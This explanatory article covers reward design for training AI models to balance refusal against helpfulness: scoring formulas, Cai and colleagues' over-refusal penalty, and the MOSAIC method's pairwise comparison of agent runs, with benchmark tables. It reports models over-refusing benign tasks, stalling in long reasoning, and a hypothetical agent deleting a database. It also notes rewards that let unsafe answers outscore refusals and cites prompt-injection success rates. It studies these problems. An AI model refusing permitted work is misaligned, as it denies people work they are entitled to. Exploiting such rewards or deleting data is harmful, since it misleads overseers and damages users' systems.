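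A safe final answer earns 1 point and helpfulness up to 0.2. Refusing a benign request loses 0.3, and each question loses 0.025. If an unsafe answer earns nothing and a refusal earns nothing for helpfulness, one can work out when each choice scores best. Let $h$ be the probability that the request is harmful:

$$\text{answer: } 1.2(1-h) \qquad \text{refuse: } 1 - 0.3(1-h)$$

Refusing is better than answering when $h$ is above 33%. Without the refusal penalty the threshold would be 17%, and with a refusal penalty of 1 it would be 55%. If the user's reply settles the matter, asking the user is better than refusing or answering when $h$ is between 2.5% and 95%.

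Cai and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying unsafely in early experiments where safety and over-refusal had about equal weight. With the final weights, the over-refusal penalty reduced over-refusal from 33.5% to 19.7% on a benchmark of harmless requests that look risky, compared with 24.6% for the original model. The penalty also didn't make the model less safe in ambiguous conversations, where 15.8% of outcomes were unsafe with it and 18.0% without it.

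These conversations are easier than many real ones. The simulated users with unsafe plans admitted them when the model asked. People planning deliberate harm would not, though users about to make a mistake might well answer honestly. The experiments also involved no tools, and a penalty of 0.025 points per question may be far too small. If the engineer who could approve a command is away for the weekend, asking leaves the operations agent idle for two days.

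A reward for compliance can also make an unsafe answer score higher than a refusal. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a reward that gives 0.5 points for a safe response to a sensitive request and another 1.0 for complying instead of refusing. A refusal therefore earns 0.5 and a safe, useful answer earns 1.5. If an unsafe answer still counts as compliance, it earns 1.0, twice as much as the refusal. A designer could prevent this by giving the compliance points only to safe answers.

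### Comparing whole runs

A fixed score for refusal ignores when the agent refuses. An agent that refuses at once may score the same as one that opens a confidential file first. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, therefore have a language model compare complete runs of an agent that uses tools. In their method, MOSAIC, the agent plans, can write out a safety check, and then either acts or calls a refusal tool that ends the run.

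For each task the agent makes four attempts, and the judge compares every pair. An attempt gets 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, so it can earn up to 3. The full reward also adds points for correct formatting and subtracts points for long turns. GRPO then compares the totals.

Agarwal and colleagues tested three models before and after this training. The refusal rates come from pairs of harmful and benign tasks in one benchmark, and the completion rates come from another:

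| Model | Benign tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 15% | 74% → 87% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 13% → 23% | 86% → 89% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 43% → 19% | 94% → 88% | 78% → 91% |

The effect on caution depended on the starting model. Phi-4, which had refused far too often, became much more useful and slightly less safe. Qwen3 refused more benign tasks in the first benchmark but completed nearly twice as many in the second. Before training, it got stuck in long reasoning and averaged 1,172 tokens per turn on benign tasks. Training reduced this to 262. The penalty for long turns probably contributed, since it would have subtracted about 1.9 points at the original length, so in this case a penalty seems to have reduced inaction.

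To test the comparisons, Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 with a separate score for each run. That version refused 79% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the version trained on comparisons, and attacks that planted instructions in the user's request succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 42%. But it also completed more benign tasks, 89% compared with 84%, so training on comparisons may have gained some of its added safety by giving up useful work.

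Counting wins also discards the severity of bad behaviour. Suppose one attempt finishes its tasks safely, another refuses at the start, a third finishes but deletes a database, and a fourth deletes the database without finishing anything. If the judge ranks them in that order, they get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. They would get the same points if the third and fourth had only misspelled a filename and the ranking stayed the same. The judge's preferences determine how much completed work outweighs a refusal, and the designer influences those preferences through the prompt but never states them as a number.

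Comparisons also don't guarantee that an agent will stop refusing or doing nothing. If the agent refuses a legitimate task in the same way on all four attempts, every comparison is a tie and each attempt gets 1.5 points. The agent can learn to do the task only if it sometimes tries or the developer adds an example of the work done properly.
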